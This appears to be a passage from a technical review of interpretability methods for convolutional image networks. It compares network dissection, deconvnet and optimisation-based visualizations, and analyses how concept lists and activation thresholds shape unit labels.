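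### Networks trained without human labels

All the networks so far were trained on categories that people had assigned to images. In *self-supervised* training, the task comes from the data itself. A network might restore the order of shuffled image pieces, add colour to a grey photograph, follow an object through a video or predict the sound that goes with a scene. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 networks trained on such tasks. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant, so they are a good test of whether AlexNet's design is enough to produce object detectors in conv5.

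The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors in conv5 but relatively few object detectors, and all had far fewer unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet or Places. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) shows the best-matching concept in each of the three leading categories for four of these self-supervised networks.

| Training task | Best-matching concepts, with IoU |
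|---|---|
| Predict sound | chequered (0.102), car (0.063), head (0.061) |
| Solve image puzzles | head (0.091), perforated (0.085), sky (0.069) |
| Add colour | dotted (0.140), head (0.056), sky (0.048) |
| Track objects in video | chequered (0.167), grass (0.120), red (0.100) |

A texture has the highest score in three of the four. To explain the exceptions to the texture pattern, Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars, which make noise, helps a network predict sound, and that solving puzzles requires a network to learn how the parts of objects fit together. Recognising texture may be enough for adding colour or tracking something.

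The texture counts may be too high. Raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels on texture units in conv5 of the Places-trained AlexNet, compared with 75% of those on object units. Some units with labels such as "dotted" or "chequered" may respond to a shape or pattern that is not labelled in Broden. The self-supervised networks would then have fewer true texture detectors than counted, but they would not have any more object detectors.

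The weak form could still hold for these networks, since Zhou and colleagues report only conv5 and object detectors could be more common there than in conv1. But depth alone doesn't make a layer contain mostly object detectors, because the mix of types at the same depth depends heavily on the training task, even in networks with nearly the same design.

It is less clear whether the many late textures contradict the strong form. The self-supervised networks might go through the same stages as AlexNet but not get as far, so their conv5 resembles an earlier layer of a supervised network. Or their concept types might follow no particular order. Labels for conv1 to conv4 would distinguish these possibilities.

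The colourisation network is a more direct exception. It takes grey images as input, and Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in its conv5. Its earlier layers cannot have a normal colour stage either. At most, a unit could match black, white or grey by brightness. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this and the other networks that units represent the concepts a task requires. The lack of colour detectors has a simpler explanation, since no unit can detect what is missing from the input. Either way, the strong form cannot be a general law of convolutional networks, because its first stage depends on the images they receive.

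Object detectors can appear without labels for individual objects, as they did in the scene-trained networks. They also appeared when Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch to produce the captions of COCO, a collection in which each photograph has five descriptions. The network's last convolutional layer contained many object detectors. Since this network also differs from AlexNet in design, the result does not isolate the effect of captions. It does suggest that the appearance of object detectors depends on whether the training task rewards telling objects apart.

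The self-supervised networks had weaker features as well as fewer object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network and tested them on new image collections. The supervised networks did much better, and in a plot of accuracy against the number of unique object detectors, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters. The self-supervised tasks date from 2015 to 2017, and later methods produce much stronger features, so these results are a poor guide to the late layers of self-supervised networks in general.

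### A network that produces images

Image generators pose a different difficulty because they run in the opposite direction, from numbers to an image. In a *generative adversarial network*, one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell such images from real photographs. The generator learns, without any labels, to make its images harder to distinguish from photographs. Bau and colleagues studied a Progressive GAN, which starts with activation maps of 4×4 positions and enlarges them step by step into an image of 256×256 pixels.

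To dissect a generator, researchers compare the region where each unit is active with the objects in the image the network then produces. A unit that matches lamps is active before the image exists, so it is part of the computation that may put a lamp in that region rather than a detector of lamps.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) introduced this procedure, and Bau gives counts for four layers of a generator trained on photographs of living rooms. Each percentage below is a share of all that layer's units.

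| Layer | Units | Object | Part | Material | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 (17%) | 149 (29%) | 10 (2%) | 48% |
| 7 | 256 | 59 (23%) | 48 (19%) | 9 (4%) | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 (15%) | 8 (6%) | 11 (9%) | 30% |

Almost no units in the first layer can be labelled, apart from two that match the upper part of the ceiling. Object and part units appear in the middle layers. By layer 10, both are less common, and material units make up a larger share. Layer 4 has the most object units, but object units make up a larger share of layer 7 because it has half as many units in total.

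*GAN Dissection* describes the late layers as dominated by materials, edges and colours. The counts only partly support this, because layer 10 still has more object units than material units. The concept list for this experiment contained no edges or colours, so any units that respond to them would be among the 70% of the layer's units without a label. The direction of change is clear, but the counts don't show what share of the late units is low-level.

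A generator of kitchen images shows a similar peak. Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected all of its layers with the concept list and thresholds they had used for VGG-16. Layer 5 of 15 matched the most different objects and parts, with 19 object units, 41 part units, six colour units and one material unit. These numbers are much lower than those for the living rooms, but the two experiments used different scoring rules, so the difference is only weak evidence about the generators. Parts outnumber whole objects in this layer, as they do in layer 4 of the living-room generator but not in the last layer of VGG-16. The parts again include halves of objects.

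The weak form does not hold in the generator if depth is measured from the input. Object units first become more common and then less common, and the layers closest to the output have the simplest concepts. Much of the disagreement disappears if depth is measured from the image instead, because in both the classifiers and the generators, the layers next to the pixels have units for materials, colours and edges, and object units appear further away.

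The two kinds of network still differ at the end furthest from the pixels. VGG-16 matches the most objects in its last convolutional layer, while the generator's first layer matches none. Resolution may contribute, since the first layer's 4×4 map has only 16 positions for a whole room and can hardly outline a sofa. But it is not a severe limit, because layer 4 has 235 object and part units on a map of just 8×8. A more likely reason is that a classifier's last convolutional layer leads to a decision about what the image contains, and object detectors help with that decision. A generator's first layer instead receives random numbers, which have no meaning until the following layers give them one.

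## Comparison with deconvolution visualizations

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described a progression from simple to complex features four years before network dissection. Their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied a network much like AlexNet and relied on pictures instead of counts. They made the pictures with a *deconvnet*, or deconvolutional network, which traces one activation back through the layers to produce an image of the structure that caused it. Their account of the layers resembles the one from dissection. How much evidence this resemblance provides depends on whether the pictures are reliable and whether both methods could be wrong in the same way.

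### From one activation back to the pixels

The deconvnet has no training of its own. It reuses the trained network's filters in reverse order, but it needs one ordinary run of the network first, because max-pooling discards information that the way back requires. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run an image through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records *switches*.
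2. Pick one activation, meaning one position in one unit's map, and set every other activation in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool, if the layer has a pooling step: return each value to the position that the switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify, so that the reconstructed maps contain no negative values, like the network's own.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value back over the positions that fed into it.
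6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, until the result is an image.

Suppose a 2×2 pooling window holds the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, with the 7 at the top right. The network passes on the 7 and the switch records "top right". If a value of 4 arrives at this window on the way back, the deconvnet puts the 4 at the top right and zeros in the other three places.

The finished picture looks like a small piece of the original image in which structures appear stronger the more they contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5 of a network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the nine strongest activations across the validation images, projected each one separately, and printed the resulting pictures beside the image patches they came from. Nine pictures are more informative than one because their differences indicate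 what can change while the unit stays active.

The deconvolution visualizations showed units in layer 2 for corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units for similar textures, such as mesh patterns, and for text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Units in layer 5 responded to entire objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

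The pictures of early layers also revealed enough about the network to help improve it. When Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to AlexNet, they noticed that its first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that the second layer's pictures contained artefacts from the first layer's large stride. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The correct class was missing from the five best guesses for 18.1% of validation images in their own copy of AlexNet, and for 16.5% with the new design.

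### The two accounts side by side

The dissection column below gives the most common types among the interpretable units of the AlexNet trained on Places205.

| Layer | Deconvnet pictures | Dissection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, edges combined with colours | Texture 42%, colour 36%, object 17% | Partial: colour in both, but Broden has no edges or corners |
| 3 | Textures, mesh patterns, text | Object 44%, texture 26%, colour 18% | Weak: objects already lead in dissection |
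| 4 | Dog faces, birds' legs | Object 49%, texture 28%, part 7% | Partial: the pictures suggest more parts |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses | Object 59%, texture 12%, scene 11% | Good |

Dissection has no labels for edges and corners, so it can give units that detect them only an ill-fitting label or none. Bau and colleagues show a unit as late as conv4 that dissection labeled "crosswalk" but people had described as "horizontal lines". Someone looking at deconvnet pictures can write "corner" even if it isn't on a list of labels.

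The results for layer 4 seem to disagree mainly because the two networks were trained differently. Crowd workers described an AlexNet that was trained on ImageNet, as Zeiler and Fergus's network was, and found that object parts were most common around conv4, so one would expect dog faces and birds' legs there.

The mismatch in layer 3 is harder to explain. Some of the dissection labels are doubtful, since Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted only 57% of the automatic labels on conv3's object units. If the unit types come from those labels, and every rejected object label should have been a texture label, conv3 would have about 111 texture units and 62 object units instead of 64 and 109. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that label errors could in principle change which type is more common.

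The layers also do not correspond exactly. The Zeiler and Fergus network starts with 7×7 filters and smaller strides, so a unit in its layer 3 can draw on a region 75 pixels wide, assuming that the network's second layer kept AlexNet's 5×5 filters. That is halfway between the 51 pixels of AlexNet's conv2 and the 99 of its conv3, and the layer's mix of concepts might be halfway between theirs too. Colour and texture still dominate conv2 but not conv3, so a layer in between could easily contain mostly textures, though nobody has dissected the Zeiler and Fergus network to check.

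### Nine pictures or every position

Bau and colleagues matched units with labels automatically because, they argue, visualisations reduce a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted". Zeiler and Fergus did the interpreting themselves. They had no independent raters, no rule for when nine pictures have something in common and no count of how many units fitted each description, so a layer described as "textures" could contain a large minority of object units. They chose the displayed units at random, which protects against cherry-picking in the figure, but the examples they name in the text are still the ones they found striking.

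The visualizations also cover a much smaller portion of a unit's activity than dissection does. After pooling, each map in layer 5 of the Zeiler and Fergus network has 6×6 positions, or 1.8 million over the 50,000 validation images. The visualizations show the top nine, or one in 200,000, while dissection uses the top 0.5%, or one in 200. A unit can look very consistent in its nine best images and much less so in its best ten thousand, so the visualizations probably make units seem more selective than dissection does.

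Because dissection uses a fixed vocabulary of concepts, it can miss a consistent unit that a person would recognise immediately. Deconvolution visualizations are therefore better evidence of which types are missing from the list, although dissection is better evidence of how common a type is.

One unit in layer 5 shows why the patches alone are not enough. Its nine patches show different foreground objects, but according to Zeiler and Fergus, the projections show that the unit responds to the grass in the background. A person who saw only the patches might fail to interpret the unit, or might wrongly name it after an animal that appeared in two of them. Late units are especially prone to this problem because their patches cover so much of the image.

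Dissection avoids the problem, because a unit that is active on grass can score well for "grass" regardless of what is in the foreground, and would then count as an object detector. Zeiler and Fergus describe layer 5 as responding to entire objects, which does not fit grass very well. Both methods can therefore give accurate descriptions of the unit and still place it differently in the progression.

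### What a deconvnet computes

The grass example depends on the projection being right, and Zeiler and Fergus justified their backward steps mostly as sensible approximations. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed how these steps relate to the *gradient*, which measures how much an activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient has an exact meaning, and networks trained by backpropagation already compute gradients.

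They found that the two procedures are almost identical. Passing a gradient back through a convolution means applying the flipped filter, exactly as the deconvnet does. Passing it back through max-pooling means sending it to the position of the maximum, which is what the switches do. The only difference is in the rectification step. Write X for the value that entered the rectification in the original run and R for the signal arriving from the layer above:

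- gradient: keep R where X > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvnet: keep R where R > 0, otherwise 0

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, later combined the two rules in *guided backpropagation*, which keeps R only where both X and R are positive. With invented numbers for four positions, the three rules give:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
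|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (original run) | 3 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| R (from above) | 2 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 2, the deconvnet passes on a signal even though the network's value there was zero after rectification. At position 3, it discards the evidence that more activity there would weaken the chosen unit. The result is no longer a gradient and has no equally simple meaning. Pictures made from true gradients are fuzzy, while deconvnet pictures have clear outlines, so this small change accounts for much of their readability.

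The switches raise a different doubt because they come from the image, not the unit. Springenberg and colleagues studied a network with twelve convolutional layers and no max-pooling, so they could run a deconvnet without switches and therefore without an input image. This produced one clear pattern per filter in the first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. They explain that an early unit responds to patterns that vary little, so a single pattern can represent it, whereas a late unit responds to many different arrangements of pixels, which no single image can represent.

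"Striving for Simplicity" concludes that a deconvnet with switches is conditioned on an image and "does not directly visualize learned features". This makes deconvnet evidence about how concepts change across layers more reliable for corners and edges than for whole objects. Unfortunately, the visualizations agree best with dissection in layer 5, where they depend most on the input image.

### Changing the unit and keeping the image

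If a picture describes a unit, it should change when we keep the same image but choose a different unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this on two layers of AlexNet, pool5 and fc8, the final layer of class scores. They kept the switches from one image and started the backward pass from the most active unit, then from another unit chosen at random, and finally from a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly those from the deepest layers.

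To measure how much the switches reveal about the image, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct the input from a layer's output. They also gave some of these networks the original run's switches or its *rectification masks*, which record where values were positive. Adding only the switches gave a reconstruction error 36% lower than adding only the masks. Both contain only positions and signs, with no brightness or colour values, but positions are apparently enough to redraw much of a picture. They compare this to the known fact that the outlines of objects survive if one splits an image into waves and scrambles their strengths but keeps their alignment.

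They also tested whether deconvnet visualizations pick out the main object, using those from the class-score layer to guide a segmentation program on 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects. The deconvnet's average IoU was 48%, barely above the 46% from a blurred spot placed at the centre of every image. The gradient's average was 57%.

The original figure still has some value despite these results. Zeiler and Fergus searched for the images that excited each unit most, rather than showing one image for many units, so the choice of images already contains information about the unit before any projection. Mahendran and Vedaldi accept this but argue that the projection adds much less than it seems to. Their own deconvnet pictures, made with standard versions of AlexNet and VGG-16, were less sharp than the published ones, and they could not obtain the modified network used for the published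 pictures to find out why.

The grass unit is limited evidence that projections do more than redraw the image patches. If they had only redrawn the patches, they would have included the foreground objects, and the nine projections would have had as little in common as the patches. But Zeiler and Fergus chose this example for its clarity, so it cannot show how often projections pick out the relevant structure.

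### Pictures from untrained networks

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* how a backward pass can recover an image even through an untrained network. The filters of an untrained layer have random weights, so they point in all directions. Each filter that responds positively to a given patch has a positive component in the patch's direction, and the rest of the filter is random. When the backward pass adds these filters together, the random parts cancel and the patch remains.

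Guided backpropagation selects exactly the filters that matched the patch. A deconvnet does not, and it produced only noise in an untrained three-layer network without pooling, as the theory predicts. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, the picture became recognisable. The largest value in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switches lead back to such filters. This selection is imperfect, which may be why deconvnet pictures often have a texture-like pattern that is not in the image.

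The deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of a cat photograph in an untrained VGG-16, but parts of the image disappeared in the trained network. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery and attribute it to learned filters that no longer point in all directions, so that patches without edges, for example, get no response in the first layer and drop out of the picture. What is missing therefore depends on training, but much of it may be the same for every unit.

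They checked this last point on 10,000 ImageNet images by comparing the pictures for two randomly chosen classes. The pictures differed far less for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise notes that both methods give relatively detailed maps but do not discriminate between classes. These comparisons all start from the final class scores. A unit in layer 3 or 4 has fewer layers beneath it and a smaller receptive field, so its pictures may be more specific. The evidence against deconvnets is therefore weaker for the middle layers than for the final ones.

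In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether visualizations change when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights of an Inception-v3 network with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no learning.

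Adebayo and colleagues did not run this test on the deconvnet. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) included the deconvnet in a larger comparison on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 images. The deconvnet's maps, like those of most other methods with modified backward rules, did not depend on the weights of later layers. This is a serious fault in a map that explains a classification, since the last layer determines the class. It matters less for a picture of a layer 3 unit, which never uses the weights of layers 4 and 5. But the same weakness could make the picture of a layer 5 unit reflect the filters of the first few layers more than the unit's own filter, which is what a study of layer 5 is about.

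Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these tests may be unfair. If an image contains one centred object, a trained and an untrained network could both highlight it, so two similar maps would not prove that the method ignores the network. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ between the two networks. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the ResNet-18 was untrained, but only the relevant one after the network was trained on the task.

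This shows that such maps can depend on what a network has learned. It does not address Mahendran and Vedaldi's test, which changed the unit within one trained network. Yona and Greenfeld tested only the gradient and guided backpropagation, so their defence does not directly cover the deconvnet.

### The occlusion check

Zeiler and Fergus had anticipated part of the problem with a check that needs no backward pass. They slid a grey square across an image and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure that appeared in the deconvnet picture, such as the face of a Pomeranian dog. They took this as confirmation that the pictures correspond to what stimulates the units.

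This check is a good reply to the claim that the pictures carry no information about the network. Switches cannot influence its result, and the unit's receptive field extends well beyond the dog's face, so the unit could have responded to another part of the image. The check also showed that a unit and the class score can depend on different parts of an image. In a second image, the strongest unit responded to text on a car, while the class score depended most on the wheel.

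The occlusion check is a weaker reply to Mahendran and Vedaldi. Covering a face shows that the unit's activity depends on something in that region, but not whether it depends on the eyes and noses that stand out in the pictures. A different unit might have produced nearly the same picture and also lost activity when the face was covered. The check, published for one unit in each of three images, supports the location of the highlighted structure much better than its details.

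Another experiment without projections supports the claim that layer 5 represents objects in some detail. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and recorded which values in the layer rose and which fell. They measured how much this pattern differed between photographs. The difference was 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 when the covers were placed at random. Covering an eye therefore changed layer 5 fairly consistently across the dogs. Five photographs are very few, but the result fits the dissection finding that conv5 still has some part detectors among its many object detectors.

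### Pictures made by optimisation

A different technique does without photographs. *Feature visualization by optimisation* begins with a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit. Simonyan and colleagues used it for entire classes. They searched for an image I that makes the following quantity large:

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the network's score for the class. The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the score instead of the class probability because the search can raise a probability by making the other classes less likely. The resulting images often combined several aspects of a class.

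The appendix to *Feature Visualization* applies optimisation to every unit in GoogLeNet's nine blocks.

| Block | Description of the images |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Textures, more complex in 3b but still local |
| 4a, 4b | Complex patterns and the first parts of objects, such as dog eyes |
| 4c, 4d | Wheels, palm trees, houses, animal snouts |
| 4e | Particular animal species, complex textures, units with several concepts |
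| 5a | Specific concepts, such as candles and traffic lights, in images that are harder to read |
| 5b | Mostly collages without clear meaning |

Up to block 4e, the optimised images show the familiar progression from textures to parts and objects. This fits the dissection of GoogLeNet, where 4e had the best units for four of the five objects compared. The last block, 5b, had the best unit for the fifth, but most of its optimised images have no recognisable subject. The network might combine concepts in 5b that people would keep apart, or a single synthetic image might poorly summarise a unit that responds to such varied inputs.

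Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons why optimised images avoid the fault they found in deconvnets. The search starts from noise rather than from a carefully chosen photograph that could supply the outlines, and the switches and masks change with the image at every step. Any texture or snout that appears must therefore come from the network's weights and the rules of the search.

Optimisation also needs a careful starting point and does not show which variations a unit tolerates, as Zeiler and Fergus note. The search finds an image that small changes cannot improve, but it may not be the best one, and a different starting point can lead to a different image. The penalty also favours certain kinds of image, so the resulting image's appearance depends partly on the researcher's settings.

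*Feature Visualization* contains images that would mislead a reader. The optimised image for one unit in 4e shows turtle shells, but the unit also responds to fretted instruments such as guitars. Another unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. From 4d onwards, the appendix recommends checking each image against photographs that activate the unit and against a varied set of optimised images. A reader who follows this advice relies partly on strongly activating photographs, much like someone looking at the nine patches of Zeiler and Fergus.

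### How independent the agreement is

Dissection and deconvnets both find more complex concepts in later layers, and a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain this because their most obvious faults differ. Dissection never runs the network backwards, so the deconvnet's switches and rectification rule cannot explain why dissection assigns object labels to conv5 units. Zeiler and Fergus did not use Broden, so its long list of objects cannot have influenced their description of layer 5. They also used a different network and different images.

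In the late layers, the deconvnet projections add little to the photographs chosen for each unit. The layer 5 result is best treated as two researchers' interpretation of nine strongly activating images per unit, with some help from the projections in locating the relevant structure. The crowd workers of 2014 also named units from strongly activating images, so their agreement with Zeiler and Fergus is more a repetition on a much larger scale than a separate confirmation. The projections add more information in the early layers, but Broden lacks labels for what they show there.

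Up to the middle of the network, optimised images are the most independent of the three views because they use neither labelled masks nor photographs. They support the finding that textures give way to parts and objects, but they become hard to interpret near the output. It is still uncertain at which layer objects become dominant. Dissection places this at conv3 in AlexNet, while Zeiler and Fergus's pictures suggest layer 4 or 5 in a network with smaller early receptive fields.

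All three methods also examine units only when they are strongly active, and optimisation pushes the activation as high as possible. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to many other things could therefore look like a dog detector in all three.

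## How the concept list and the thresholds shape the result

Researchers can change the concept list, the active fraction of 0.5% or the IoU cut-off of 0.04 without changing the network. These settings are the same for every layer, so they cannot produce a difference between layers on their own. But they can exaggerate or hide one if they favour some concept types or suit late units better than early ones.

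### Missing words for early units

Broden lacks lines, curves and colour contrasts, as well as edges and corners. These gaps can make a unit look either more or less high-level than it is. In AlexNet's conv4, the label "crosswalk" made a unit for horizontal lines look more high-level, and the label "chequered" made a unit for windows look less high-level.

Finding out how many units this affects requires descriptions that don't come from a fixed list. Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI wrote such descriptions for the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and grouped the units that detect similar things. They relied on optimised images, the photographs that activated each unit and its connections to the neighbouring layers. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the survey, 85% of the units in the first layer detect either lines or contrasting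 colours.

| Layer | Units | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts (85% together) |
| 2 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position, colour contrasts, coarse patterns |
| 3 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrasts |
| 4 (block 3a) | 256 | Curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, high-low frequency, black and white |
| 5 (block 3b) | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals and other curved shapes, fur, small heads |

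Broden has no concept for most of these groups. Even its colour concepts poorly describe units that detect colour contrasts, because a unit that responds where blue meets yellow isn't a detector for either colour.

The groups are a human classification too. Olah's team studied some units in depth but gave many others only a few minutes, and they leave open whether the groups are natural or merely convenient. The evidence is best for curve detectors, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines in block 3b. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Images optimised to activate these units contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate them strongly. Artificially drawn curves activate a unit only near its own orientation,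 while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. *Zoom In* also uses the units' connections as evidence that they detect curves.

High-low frequency detectors are less intuitive. They respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the researchers looked for other patterns that might activate the same units by generating sets of optimised images that had to differ from one another. All of the images contained the contrast between fine and smooth.

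To label such units, somebody would have to add "curve" or "boundary" to the concept list and also draw a new kind of mask, because Broden's masks mark areas and a boundary lies between two areas.

The labels missing from Broden affect the first layers and the slightly later ones differently. According to *Curve Detectors*, researchers widely agree that edge filters often form in the first convolutional layer, so AlexNet's conv1 presumably has many of them. Raters accepted only 26% of the automatic labels on conv1's texture units, so "texture" there is probably a catch-all for patterns that Broden has no label for. Labeling edges as textures does little to distort the general progression, because an edge is at least as simple as a texture.

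In block 3b of InceptionV1, Olah's team found that dissection often labelled simple units as object detectors even though they correlated only weakly with those objects. One unit's best match was "cat", although it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. If such labels are common, published counts include too many object units in the early and middle layers, and the real shift towards objects is larger than those counts show.

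Network dissection can miss concepts in late layers as well. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which is not in Broden, and the leg of a wooden stool, which would overlap with too little of a "chair" mask to score well. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units with words rather than masks, found more descriptive names for some late units, such as "graduating". It reports that network dissection works well for low-level concepts but fails on concepts missing from its dataset. The claim about low-level concepts is based on example units, and the raters of AlexNet's conv1 were much less satisfied.

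La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users put any concept on the list and used a segmentation model to draw the masks. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU was 0.079 with these masks and 0.070 with human-drawn ones. They labelled only the last convolutional layer, so the gap in the early layers remains.

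### Why a looser threshold produces colours

The choice of 0.5% affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied this fraction from 0.25% to 4% for conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. A threshold tighter than 0.5% found fewer objects, because the small active regions missed some of them. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at 0.5%, but at looser settings the best label for both was the colour brown.

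Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to use a tight threshold, which reveals what a unit responds to most specifically. But part of the effect follows from the IoU formula, whatever the unit detects. Let m be the fraction of pixels on which the unit is active and l the fraction that a concept covers. The shared area cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the area they cover together cannot be smaller than the larger. Therefore

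IoU ≤ min(m, l) / max(m, l)

which is m/l whenever the concept covers more than the unit's active region. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%, on average. With m = 0.005, the IoU for such a colour cannot exceed 0.005 / 0.091 = 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can reach an IoU above 0.04 for it, even if every active pixel has that colour.

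The table gives the highest possible IoU for concepts of different sizes, calculated from the formula without data from any network.

| Concept covers | m = 0.0025 | m = 0.005 | m = 0.01 | m = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9.1% (average colour) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 12.5% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
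| 20% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Raising a unit's active area from 0.5% to 4% of the pixels multiplies the highest possible IoU by eight for an average colour and divides it by eight for a small object. At 0.5%, a unit needs 74% of its active area on an average colour to reach the 0.04 cut-off, but only 8% on an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels.

Chance overlap affects scores more when the activation threshold is looser. Suppose a unit's active pixels fall on colours and on a particular small object only as often as random pixels would. If the threshold leaves 4% of pixels active, the unit scores 0.029 for a colour with average coverage, 0.034 for a colour that covers 20% of the pixels, and 0.004 for the small object.

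This example uses invented numbers to show how a horse unit can become a brown unit. Horses cover 0.3% of the pixels and brown covers 12%. At the standard threshold, 30% of the unit's active area lies on horses and 60% on brown pixels, since many horses are brown.

| Active fraction | Label | Shared area | Covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Horse | 0.15% | 0.65% | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | Brown | 0.30% | 12.2% | 0.02 |
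| 4% | Horse | 0.24% | 4.06% | 0.06 |
| 4% | Brown | 1.40% | 14.6% | 0.10 |

At 4%, the unit covers more of the horses than before, and a smaller share of its active area is brown (35%). The unit is nevertheless labeled "brown" because its active area is now much larger than all the horses together.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found the same tendency with looser thresholds, up to the top half of all activations. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges from weak to strong and labelled each range with a combination of up to three concepts. In a ResNet-18, the weakest range received mostly colours or very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", in 93% of units. The two strongest ranges never received such labels, but in untrained networks all five ranges did, so the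 search apparently defaults to colours when activations are random. A colour label at a loose threshold is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects a colour.

La Rosa and colleagues doubt that size alone explains why thresholds matter, because colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. They are probably comparing areas only within images that contain the concept. Across a whole dataset the averages cannot be similar, since eleven colours divide up the same pixels as hundreds of objects. The limit on IoU depends on coverage across the whole dataset, so their argument does not rule out that limit as the explanation.

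Their other argument is better. They compared ranges of equal width at the top and bottom of a unit's activations and found different mixes of concept types. The limit depends only on a range's width, so it cannot explain this difference. They conclude that a unit responds to different concepts at different activation levels. Both explanations are probably right, in that a looser threshold changes the limit and also adds weaker, less specific responses.

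In AlexNet, the standard threshold puts colours at a disadvantage in every layer, yet colour detectors still make up 63% of the interpretable units in conv1, so the threshold cannot have created that majority. It may well have made colour detectors look rarer than they are in conv5, where a unit that responds to a brown object will usually be labelled with the object rather than the colour.

The 2020 VGG-16 study used 1% instead of 0.5%, which doubles the limit for colours, so any colour that covers less than 25% of the pixels can pass the cut-off. Its colour counts are therefore not comparable with those from 2017. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) used the original 0.5% to dissect conv4_3 and conv5_3 in two trained copies of VGG-16. The lower layer had more low-level concepts, such as parts and textures, and the higher layer had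 more high-level ones. This supports the progression from low-level to high-level concepts at a fixed threshold and with texture labels, which the 2020 list lacked.

### Scores on different scales

A unit takes the label with the highest IoU, even though a score of 0.1 for a texture doesn't mean the same as 0.1 for a colour. The method calculates each score only over images that have labels of the same type, and every image has colour labels, but only a small minority have texture labels.

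In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 images of equal size, 1,000 have a texture label. Areas below are measured in images, so a unit that is active on 0.5% of all pixels has an active area of 50. Most of that area is red, and a little of it lies on images labelled "dotted".

| Candidate label | Images counted | Active area | Concept area | Shared | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.154 |
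| Red | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 40 | 0.078 |
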